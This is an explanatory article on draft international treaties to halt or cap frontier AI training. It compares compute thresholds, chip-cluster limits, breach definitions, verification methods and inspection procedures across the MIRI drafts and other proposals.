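# Deciding and answering a breach in draft treaties to halt or cap frontier AI training

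## The treaty drafts and what they would forbid

A halt treaty is an agreement between states that bans or caps the training of AI systems above a stated limit. Developers build these systems through training, which passes large amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips. Training is an attractive stage to regulate because the chips are costly and few companies make them. Researchers and campaign groups have published proposals for such a treaty since 2023, but none is in force. Any such treaty would need rules for cases where one state suspects another of cheating. These rules would define a breach, the evidence needed to prove it, who officially decides that a state has broken the treaty (a breach finding), and the penalties that follow. Some proposals include no penalties, while others go as far as a series of escalating penalties that ends in armed force.

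The main motive for the drafts is fear of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans at all or nearly all mental tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, wrote the two most detailed drafts. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds ASI with present methods. Many experts put the danger lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, once AI can outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues argue that even 10% is far beyond the risk that governments accept from, say,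 a nuclear plant.

The case for stopping by treaty rather than alone starts from rivalry between countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a pact binding only those two countries might hold for a couple of years. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses a similar gap of about seven months between American and Chinese models. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, add that the supply chain for AI chips crosses many borders, so no country can check compliance by itself.

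The MIRI paper acknowledges that a halt would have serious drawbacks, including lost benefits from better AI, the end of the American lead, leaks of secrets through inspections, and new state powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. A state that had given up this much would have a motive to cheat and a reason to suspect its rivals of cheating.

### How the drafts measure training

Most of the proposals measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations, called FLOP (floating-point operations), that the chips perform during it. This number is a total for the whole run, whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Totals are written as powers of ten, so 10^24 FLOP is a one followed by 24 zeros, and 10^23 is a tenth of that. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A training threshold is the number of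 FLOP above which a treaty bans a run or puts it under supervision.

FLOP are only an indirect measure of danger. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a system can do, but no one can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it, whereas computation can be counted. Scholefield and colleagues treat a threshold as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. The measure's weakness is that better methods can produce more capable systems from the same computation. Finke argues that a cap on computing power will not pause AI development at all, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

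The MIRI authors accept the point, citing an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, one year's progress would let a run at a limit of 10^24 FLOP achieve what had taken 3 × 10^24, the size of DeepSeek-V3's training run. Their drafts therefore also restrict research into better training methods and let officials lower the thresholds later.

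Chips need a separate measure because a treaty must cover hardware that is not yet being used for anything forbidden. The MIRI drafts use the H100-equivalent, which is the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia AI chip. The drafts set its speed at 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, the usual standard. Any other chip counts as a fraction or multiple of that.

The drafts use this unit to define a covered chip cluster as a set of linked AI chips totaling more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as linked if they are in the same place, if the connections between their housings carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on a task together. Three standard servers of eight H100s each, in one building, would qualify. States would have to declare every such cluster, keep it in a facility open to inspection, and accept monitoring of its use. Sixteen H100s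 cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals, though MIRI compares the limit to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

The figure of 16 comes from a calculation that links the two measures. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips run at half their top speed but use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the two adjustments cancel. Sixteen chips then perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. They need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where supervision begins, and two years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins. Someone with an undeclared set of chips just under the limit could therefore pass the lower threshold quite easily, but not the upper one. The drafts also require a developer to report either the raw number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that using lower-precision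 numbers cannot shrink the total.

### Seven proposals, three of them written as treaties

Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), one of two proposals from 2023, outlines what a treaty should contain. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, TAISC would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP and allow only a single Joint AI Safety Laboratory to train between 10^23 FLOP and that limit. The laboratory would also study how to make AI safe. The treaty would also create an international commission.

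In November 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a full legal text, the "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence" (the "compute-cap draft"). It has fourteen articles and would take effect 60 days after a second state ratified it. Regulation would start at 10^21 FLOP, the lowest threshold in any of these proposals. *Taking control* (2023), their companion paper, adds a higher limit of 10^24 FLOP, above which, as Scholefield and colleagues report, only a multinational consortium called MAGIC could build models. Under the plan in that paper, the first country to adopt a national cap would draft the treaty and invite others to join, and the members would then meet at least once a year to reconsider the threshold. The compute-cap draft commits its members to negotiate an enforcement agency but does not create one itself.

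Miotti and Bilge later wrote *A Narrow Path* (2024) with Dave Kasten and James Newport for ControlAI, a campaign group. This phased policy plan begins with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful systems, then moves towards international institutions and eventually AI that is powerful and safe. It again relies on training computation, which the four consider easier to monitor than a model's number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets).

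The proposal from PauseAI (2024), a protest and lobbying movement, is shorter still. It is a web page of measures that a treaty should include, in a version dated October 9, 2024. All members of the United Nations would sign. No one could train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4, the OpenAI model of 2023, unless its safety were guaranteed, which PauseAI concedes may never happen. A system counts as more powerful if it is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, has more than 10^12 parameters, or has abilities that its developer expects to exceed GPT-4's. PauseAI asks for an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. The page lists nine or ten ways to detect a forbidden training run but no penalties.

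The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that draws attention to threats to human survival, first proposed its conditional treaty in 2024. Scholefield and colleagues set it out in full the next year, as a list of recommended provisions at the end of a review of other proposals. Unlike the other drafts, it forbids nothing in advance. Developers above a computation threshold would have to submit to audits, and training would stop only if AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced systems for dangers, found the risk unacceptable. The institutes would set the threshold and decide how to count computation toward it. This omission matters because experts disagree on whether to include the computation spent on improving a model after its initial training, or on running it. Scholefield and colleagues also reject the exemption that TAISC and *Taking control* give to an international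 laboratory.

MIRI published two draft treaties in 2025. A talk that August, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, previewed the idea, and in September MIRI published *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (the September draft) alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The drafters write, "We are not policymakers and we are not well-versed in international law," and call their numbers guesses. The draft is nonetheless laid out as a treaty, with articles, definitions and notes on precedent, and it would set up an International Superintelligence Agency under an Executive Council of 15 states. In November MIRI's Technical Governance Team, to which Scher and colleagues belong, published a revised agreement of fifteen articles (the November draft) as an appendix to their report. Its Executive Council begins with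 two members, the United States and China.

Both MIRI drafts define ASI as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and both use the same three thresholds. They ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. The second ban is included because many large models are already on the open internet, and a treaty couldn't stop people from using them but could stop anyone from improving them much. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP are allowed under supervision. The technical body, the expert staff that monitors the treaty, can authorise exceptions for applications such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

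For runs in that middle band, the September draft requires the developer's government to report the run beforehand. The agency is taken to have consented if it does not reply within 30 days, though it can ask for more time. The November draft bars the run from starting until an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, have approved it in writing, and it allows only techniques on an approved list. Even a laboratory in Boston training a model of modest size would need a Chinese inspector's approval. This is probably the most intrusive rule in any of the proposals, and it shows how far the November draft relies on the two rivals monitoring each other.

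| Text | Form | Training thresholds | Who decides | Penalties written in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAISC (2023) | Blueprint | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP: ban. 10^23: joint laboratory only | New international commission | None in Scholefield and colleagues' account |
| Compute-cap draft (2023) | Treaty in articles | 10^21: regulation | Members' meetings; agency to be negotiated | Enforcement left to the future agency |
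| *A Narrow Path* (2024) | Policy plan | 20-year moratorium on the most powerful systems | New international institutions | No treaty articles to hold them |
| PauseAI (2024) | List of measures | 10^25, or 10^12 parameters, or abilities beyond GPT-4: ban until safety is guaranteed | Agency like the IAEA | No |
| Conditional treaty (2024, 2025) | List of provisions | No figure; safety institutes set it | Network of AI safety institutes | No; each state enforces |
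| September draft (2025) | Treaty in articles | 10^24: ban. 10^23 for existing models: ban. 10^22: report first | Council of 15 states | Yes, including destruction of chips |
| November draft (2025) | Treaty in articles | 10^24: ban. 10^23 for existing models: ban. 10^22: approval first | United States and China | Yes, from extra monitoring to force |

These limits are low by the standards of existing law. The European Union's AI Act classifies models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing "systemic risk" and imposes extra duties on their developers, but it allows them to be built. The MIRI drafts would forbid new models at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of that threshold. Their authors estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2025.

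Even the fullest texts leave several definitions open. Both MIRI drafts leave the exact meaning of "AI chip" to an unwritten annex, and acknowledge that their definition of AI may be too broad, since it could cover a spellchecker. The thresholds also apply only to training, not to running finished models. Scher and colleagues argue that controls on everyday use would be far more invasive, but this justifies the choice only as long as no existing model is dangerous enough to need them.

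Two later publications restate the November draft without altering it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a shorter version on July 15, 2026, in the proceedings of the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). It keeps the same thresholds but omits the appendices, including the treaty text, for which it refers readers to the full report. MIRI's May 2026 summary covers all fifteen articles, with the same numbers and the same council of two, and describes itself as informal and heavily abbreviated. Below, "November draft" means the annotated text in the full report of November 2025.

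### Where things stand in December 2026

No halt treaty is in force. Private authors and organisations wrote all seven proposals, and Finke, writing in July 2026, still discusses such limits only as proposals. In 2025 the MIRI team saw no political will in Washington or Beijing to halt AI development. It thinks that will could grow, and cites a late-2025 statement in which tens of thousands of people called for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it is safe. In the route MIRI sketches, the United States and China would first track their own chips and tell each other about major training runs, and would adopt binding limits only after testing ways to check them.

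Governments' actions in recent months have been much looser than the treaty drafts. On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). On September 29, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), in *What's In A Name?*, describes the accord as voluntary commitments. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December.

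The signers of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9 included six countries and ten companies, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026). They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, the two states that the November draft would put in charge, did not sign.

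## What counts as a breach

A state could breach a halt treaty by exceeding a numerical limit, pursuing a forbidden aim, or failing in a duty such as admitting inspectors. Each kind of breach needs different proof. Proving that a training run was too large requires measuring it, while proving that a state sought artificial superintelligence requires evidence of what people intended. A refusal to admit inspectors is obvious to the inspectors themselves. The three would often occur together, since a government that trained a forbidden model would probably also hide it.

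Both the November draft and the compute-cap draft contain all three. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets out the compute-cap draft article by article.

| Kind of breach | November draft | Compute-cap draft |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeding a number | IV.1: training runs over the limits. V.1: a covered chip cluster outside a declared facility | II.1 and II.3: systems over 10^24 FLOP |
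| Forbidden aim or type of system | I: developing ASI or seeking to | II.4: human-level AI, ASI and other highly dangerous systems |
| Failing a duty | IV.2: reporting runs and pausing them on order. X: admitting inspectors, not concealing, protecting whistleblowers | V.2: reporting large stocks of chips. VIII: reporting suspicions, protecting whistleblowers |

The other proposals each lean more heavily on one kind of test. TAISC relies on numerical limits. PauseAI adds a ban on models that their developer expects to outperform GPT-4, so a breach could depend on the developer's forecast. The conditional treaty allows large training runs until a safety institute finds the risk unacceptable, so a state would breach it mainly by failing to enforce an audit or a pause.

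Article II.1 of the compute-cap draft uses the same 10^24 FLOP limit as the MIRI drafts, but they forbid only new training above it. Article II.1 requires states to prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of systems above the limit. It has no exception for existing models, so a state would have to outlaw copies that people have already downloaded. The draft also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations and has no rule for converting the 16-bit and 8-bit operations common in AI training, so two states could count the same run differently. Its ban on human-level AI depends on performance at "a wide variety of intellectual tasks" but includes no test, so states could easily disagree over whether the ban covers a model already on sale.

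### The presumption of an ASI aim

Nobody has built ASI, so an accuser could hardly prove that a particular run would have led to it. Article II.2(a) of both MIRI drafts removes the need for that proof. AI development that violates the limits in Article IV without the technical body's explicit authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The accuser must still show that the run took place, was too large and lacked authorisation, but not what the developers wanted or what their model could do.

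The presumption matters mainly because of Article XII, which allows Protective Action (sabotage, seizure or military force) against activities "aimed at" developing ASI. An oversized training run automatically meets that condition, but a hidden data centre does not, because the presumption covers only Article IV and the duty to declare chips is in Article V. An accuser who found undeclared chips but no training run would still have to argue that the chips were meant for developing ASI.

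Scher and colleagues want a treaty strong enough to stop people from creating ASI by accident, since nobody knows where the point of no return lies. On that view, a developer's sincere denial that it is seeking ASI matters little, because the run is just as dangerous either way. This seems a good reason to ban large runs whatever their purpose, but a weaker reason to presume that they are attempts to build ASI. Dozens of models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and none was ASI. The drafters also set the limit below the level at which they expected AI to become dangerous, to leave a margin. Most runs slightly over the limit would therefore be ordinary commercial projects, and the presumption would usually be false.

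The text also leaves open whether an accused state can rebut the presumption, for example by handing over the training code and data. It is also unclear whether the "limits" it covers are only the two outright bans or include the rule that training runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval. If the approval rule counts, a university group that trained a model for ten days on 16 H100s without approval would be legally presumed to have been trying to build a machine that could destroy humanity.

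### How far sixteen chips can go

Article V lets people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside declared facilities, provided they do not link or rotate them to evade monitoring. At the speed already worked out (16 × 990 × 10^12, or about 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second), such a set would pass 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. Scher and colleagues call the assumptions behind this speed realistic but optimistic, and conclude that Article IV's ban on new models is somewhat impractical to break with undeclared chips. The article's ban on further training of existing models is easier to break because it begins at 10^23 FLOP, which a permitted set of 16 chips could reach in 73 days.

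gpt-oss-120B is an OpenAI model that anyone can download and that took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Article II.7 of the November draft classes any new training of it as post-training, so the limit of 10^23 FLOP applies. But the limits apply to each run, and runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. Twelve runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP would take the 16 chips about 79 days and total slightly more than 10^23 FLOP. The draft has no rule for adding successive runs together, so it is unclear whether these would count as twelve lawful runs or one forbidden run.

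It is hard to say how much such training could add to an old model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data. But o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o scored 127, in large part because of reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good answers. The comparison does not include the FLOP used in this stage, so we can't tell from it whether a limit of 10^23 would have prevented the improvement. The comparison does support a separate limit for later training.

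### Fixed limits and better algorithms

The times above show only how fast 16 chips can perform operations. The drafters assume that, as methods improve, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. The table applies that rate to a model that takes 10^24 FLOP at the start.

| Years later | FLOP needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s | H100s needed to do it in two years |
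|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days | 0.2 |

After a little over four years, a developer could match the original model while staying below even the threshold for supervision. The chip limit would weaken at the same rate. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them may be neither possible nor morally acceptable. This is their main argument for restricting research as well as training.

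Some of the margin may already be gone. The drafters judged the limit of 10^24 FLOP against the methods of mid-2025. If training efficiency triples each year, a run of that size sixteen months later would be equivalent to one of about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2025, so a treaty signed in December 2026 with the same limit would allow models more capable than DeepSeek-V3. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

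Newer data raise the possibility that threefold a year is too slow. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss, expressed as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

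This does not mean that efficiency is improving by a factor of 21 each year. Loss and efficiency are different quantities, and loss also falls when a developer uses more computation, which a treaty would prevent. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong contributor gw argues that the jump fits what was already known about OpenAI. The company had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once and moved to larger runs. If that is right, part of the acceleration came from larger runs, which a halt treaty would have prevented, and part came from a research backlog that will not recur. There are also doubts about the measurement. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the researcher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its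 test set is small.

Improvements at the frontier may also do less for the smaller runs that a treaty would permit. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods bring little benefit at small scale and more as runs grow. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested progress at small scale by combining the published model designs and public data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. With 10^19 FLOP, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better designs 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold over six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. These runs used a thousandth of the computation at which the MIRI drafts begin supervision, so they do not establish the rate that matters for a treaty, which is the rate between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

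Limiting a model's loss instead of its training computation would avoid the need to keep revising the threshold. A more efficient training method would bring a developer closer to a loss limit, whereas under a FLOP limit it allows a more capable model with the same computation. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, speaking personally, considers loss a much better measure than computation alone. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes loss as a basis for shared safety standards among AI developers, though not for a treaty.

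Loss would be an awkward definition of a breach, however. It depends only on pretraining, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, so it misses the kind of improvement that separated o3 from GPT-4o. A FLOP count also includes reinforcement learning. Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which makes their loss per piece look lower, although OpenAI staff replied that this is not hard to adjust for. In the comments, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that a developer could easily worsen a model's score while barely harming the abilities that matter. A state that wanted to cheat would have every reason to do this. Counting FLOP still seems the better basis for an accusation, but only if someone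 keeps lowering the limits.

### Limits that change during a run

The two full treaty texts lower their limits at very different speeds. The compute-cap draft requires states to review the thresholds in Geneva at least once a year, and its Article III acknowledges that dangerous AI will need less computation over time. If the computation needed fell to a third each year, a limit that was right at one meeting would be three times too high a year later.

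Under Article III.4(d)(i) of the November draft, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of a covered chip cluster or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Each member of the council can veto the technical body's decisions, so the United States or China could presumably end the change sooner. The draft has no rule on whether the Director-General can reissue a change after it lapses.

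Suppose inspectors have approved a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP on 1,000 H100s, which would take a little over nine days at the speed assumed above. On the seventh day, with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP complete, the Director-General lowers the ban from 10^24 to 5 × 10^23. The run is now over the limit, and the draft has no transitional rule for it. The developer could point to the inspectors' written approval, but the inspectors represent the United States and China, while the presumption of an ASI aim depends on authorisation by the technical body. The draft does not make clear that the inspectors' approval counts as that authorisation. The sensible reading is that the developer must stop and that nobody has broken the treaty unless it carries on. A real treaty would need to state this explicitly, especially as many runs of this size would finish before the council had to vote.

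Lowering the chip limit would affect more people. Scher and colleagues mention that it might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents. Anyone with 9 to 16 H100s would then have an undeclared cluster. Article V.3 gives states 120 days to find and move such clusters, but that period starts when the agreement enters into force, so it would have ended long before the change.

### Overshoots, secret projects and split runs

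A developer can also cross a fixed limit by mistake, because the estimate of total FLOP that states must submit before a run starts can be wrong. A run planned at 9 × 10^23 FLOP on the same 1,000 chips would pass 10^24 if it continued for 28 hours too long. Under Article IV.2(g) of the November draft, a state that discovers a run above the thresholds must report it to the technical body and halt it, and the run can resume only with that body's approval.

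The article does not settle whether the state has still committed a breach. On a literal reading, the overshoot already violates Article IV.1 and triggers the presumption of an ASI aim, since there is no exception for honest reporting. This gives a government a reason to keep quiet about the mistakes that most need reporting. Article XII would probably protect the state from attack, because force must be necessary and a halted run leaves little to prevent, but the council could still punish it. The draft also has no rule on what happens to the oversized model. The compute-cap draft is a little more lenient in one respect. Its Article IV requires emergency plans that can stop a run "before or immediately after" it crosses the limit, which suggests that a brief crossing need not be treated as a grave offense, though possessing the resulting model would be illegal.

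Private projects raise the problem of attribution, which is whether a state is responsible for what a company does without its knowledge. The November draft sets different standards in different articles. Article I requires each state to prevent ASI development within its borders, so a government that passed strict laws and inspected its data centres would still be in breach if it missed a secret run. Article IV.1 requires states not to "permit" oversized runs, a word that would hardly cover runs the government did not know about. For private sales of chips, Article V.2 requires only "reasonable efforts" at monitoring. The compute-cap draft is easier on governments, since it requires them to prohibit forbidden systems, take appropriate measures to enforce the ban and investigate credible threats. A government that did all this but was deceived by a company would seem to have complied.

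In the November draft, the use of force depends less on whether a breach can be attributed to a state. Article XII applies to "a State or other actor", so other countries could disable a company's chips even if the company's government had fully complied with the treaty.

Breaches are harder to judge when training crosses borders. A company might train one model on chips in three countries, using 8 × 10^23 FLOP in each. The total of 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP would be well over the ban's limit, but no country would have hosted that much. Article II.5 defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, without reference to place, so the three parts probably count as one run. The company's home state would then be the most natural one to blame, but it is unclear whether the three host states would share the blame.

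Article VIII.4 forbids states to fund, host or assist banned research, but it doesn't cover training runs. Scher and colleagues illustrate it with a company in one country whose employee, in a second, operates chips in a third. The article would apply to the host countries only if the project also involved banned research, for instance into ways of spreading training across sites to evade the limits. Inspectors would probably notice the plan beforehand in declared facilities, because developers must submit their code. The gap is more serious for undeclared chips.

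### Seriousness, intent and time to put things right

Once the Executive Council finds "a violation of the Agreement", Article XI.3 of the November draft allows the same responses whatever the violation was, from extra monitoring to a recommendation of Protective Action. A state must update its register of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any, and missing either deadline is a violation just as a secret training run is. Article XII limits the use of force to activities aimed at ASI, but the draft does not distinguish minor from serious breaches for the other penalties. Article IX requires states to punish their own researchers in proportion to the severity of the offence, and the draft could have applied the same principle to states.

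The treatment of intent is also uneven. Article X forbids "deliberate concealment measures", so an accuser would have to show that a state hid something on purpose. An oversized training run is a far graver charge, but the presumption in Article II removes the need to prove any purpose. Other duties do not depend on the violator's state of mind. Article X declares that mistreating a whistleblower, or revealing a protected identity without authorisation, is a violation, and an official who leaked a name through carelessness would seem to violate it just as much as one who did so for revenge.

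States also have no fixed time to correct a breach before penalties follow. The November draft sets deadlines for answering an accusation but not for correcting the breach, and Article IV.2(g) sets no deadline for reporting an overshoot. A single grace period for all breaches would probably not work. A state could reasonably have two weeks to correct a faulty chip register, but in that time 1,000 H100s could start and finish a forbidden training run.

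## Evidence and inspections

Both MIRI drafts leave most of the work of detecting breaches to the states themselves. Article X sets up an Information Consolidation division inside the technical body to gather what national intelligence services choose to pass on and tips from whistleblowers. It does not create an international spy agency, which Scher and colleagues argue would be unprecedented and unnecessary, since any state that fears ASI already has good reason to watch its rivals.

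### Satellites, power records and whistleblowers

Arms control treaties use the term "national technical means" for a state's own satellites, aircraft and listening equipment. The MIRI drafts adopt the term, extend it to cyber operations, and borrow the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's rule against interfering with another state's means of observation. These tools work well for detecting large data centres. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw some 70 megawatts before cooling. A site that size needs transmission lines visible even in public satellite images, and it gives off a great deal of heat.

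Small clusters are much harder to find than large ones. The table shows how Scher and colleagues rate four sources of evidence that foreign inspectors could use to look for hidden chips. The power figures are based on 700 watts per chip and exclude cooling.

| H100-equivalents | Power for the chips | Satellites and aircraft | Power monitoring | Supply-chain records | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
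| 100,000 | 70 MW | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | Somewhat useful | No | Very useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 70 kW | No | No | Very useful | Very useful |
| 16 | 11 kW | No | No | Very useful | Very useful |

Remote observation becomes unreliable for clusters as small as around 1,000 chips, which could still complete a forbidden training run within two weeks. To detect smaller clusters, a treaty would depend on paper records and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues' ratings of both methods look optimistic. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would fill a hundred clusters of 1,000 chips, and official sales records would not show where those chips are. The case for whistleblowers rests on the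 large staff that a secret state project would need, but a room with 16 chips might need only one or two people.

Article X protects anyone who reports a violation in good faith, along with their family and close associates. It also cancels confidentiality agreements that would prevent a report, and promises asylum. Existing nuclear safeguards offer informants no such protection. The drafts offer no reward, because a state might see payment as bribing its citizens to defect. Informants can stay anonymous, which makes reporting safer, but an anonymous tip is harder to judge because nobody can question its source.

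Inspectors can check intelligence reports against states' own declarations. If a foreign service finds 500 linked chips that appear on no register, their existence is already a breach. Chips at a declared site don't prove a breach by themselves, so inspectors have to work out what the chips have been used for.

### Telling forbidden training from permitted use

The drafts allow people to keep running finished models, so inspectors would have to distinguish running a model from training one. In the August 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher described the methods for doing this as "early stage research", and the MIRI paper from November 2025 still called the field nascent. Neither the talk nor the paper gives an error rate for any method.

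One approach relies on how much the chips communicate. In a common form of large-scale training, groups of chips work on different data and repeatedly exchange the resulting adjustments to the model, while a finished model can answer questions with very little traffic between groups. Inspectors could therefore greatly slow a large training run by restricting the connections between groups of, say, 64 chips. This would work only until developers learned to train with less communication, which is one reason Article VIII restricts research into distributed training. Reinforcement learning could also make training harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because much of its computation goes into having a model produce answers.

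Inspectors could also rerun a sample of an operator's declared work on other machines. The operator would declare what its chips computed and hand over enough detail to repeat it. A match would show that the declared work was real, but the operator could have left other work out, so inspectors would still need to account for all of the chips' time, for instance by measuring power, heat and network traffic.

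The most detailed evidence could come from chips that record their own activity. But the suspect owns the chips and may have a government's resources for tampering with them. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 report's estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress since that report.

If the available methods cannot give the technical body sufficient assurance about what chips are doing, Article VII requires the owner to switch them off. Doubt is therefore enough to stop work at a declared site, without a breach finding. This rule may be weakest at military data centres, where Article VII lets the technical body accept less physical access for foreign inspectors. A government would be likely to put a forbidden project there.

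### From a suspicion to an inspection

Under Article XI, a state with a concern notifies the suspected state and sends copies to the Director-General and the Executive Council. The suspected state has a few days to explain itself. If the accuser is not satisfied, it can ask the council for help, and the council can have the technical body compile documents or hold closed technical sessions. The accuser can also request a challenge inspection.

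Giving notice warns a state that is cheating. Officials may search people and vehicles leaving a site only after the council has called for an inspection. In the days between the notice and that call, the state could load 1,000 H100s, or 125 standard servers, onto a few lorries. Article X does not require notice before a request for an inspection, so an accuser could probably go straight to the council.

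MIRI modelled its inspection clause on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and is administered by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). But the convention's *Article IX* works in almost the opposite way on the central point. Any member can demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of all the members of the OPCW's council vote against it within 12 hours. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope.

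| | Chemical Weapons Convention | September draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Goes ahead unless three quarters of the council object | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
| Accused state's vote | Excluded, as is the accuser's | Counts, if it is on the council | Can veto, if it is on the council |
| Inspectors | The Director-General picks the team | Both sides must accept them | Both sides must accept them |
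| Yearly limit | None in Article IX | 20 in one Party's territory | 20 in one Party's territory |
| Unfounded requests | The accuser may have to bear costs | No rule | No rule |

On a council of 15, the convention's rule would require 12 votes to stop an inspection. The September draft requires eight votes to allow one, so a request fails if eight members, who can include the accused state, oppose it or abstain. Inspections matter most in the United States and China, the countries most able to build ASI, but the November draft lets either one block an inspection of its own territory.

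The rule on inspectors may be closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention than it looks. States can also object to individual inspectors under the convention when the OPCW circulates candidates' names, as the American Chemical Society explains. In the MIRI drafts, the technical body keeps lists of approved inspectors, which could settle most objections before any dispute. But the drafts have no rule for what happens if the accuser and the accused cannot agree on a team.

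That rule also doesn't work when the council orders an inspection based on the technical body's own analysis, as the drafts specifically allow, because there is no requesting state to approve the team. The power to order such inspections is a useful addition to the chemical weapons model, under which the staff "cannot initiate any investigation", according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). A small country might be reluctant to accuse a great power openly, and the MIRI drafts would not require it to.

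### A procedure that nobody had used

By July 2025, no state had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members had asked for other kinds of mission, and over the previous decade OPCW staff had worked in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and the United Kingdom. States also take the milder step of asking the council to obtain an explanation. France took part in a joint request of this kind in March 2026 and wrote to the council about it again in May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

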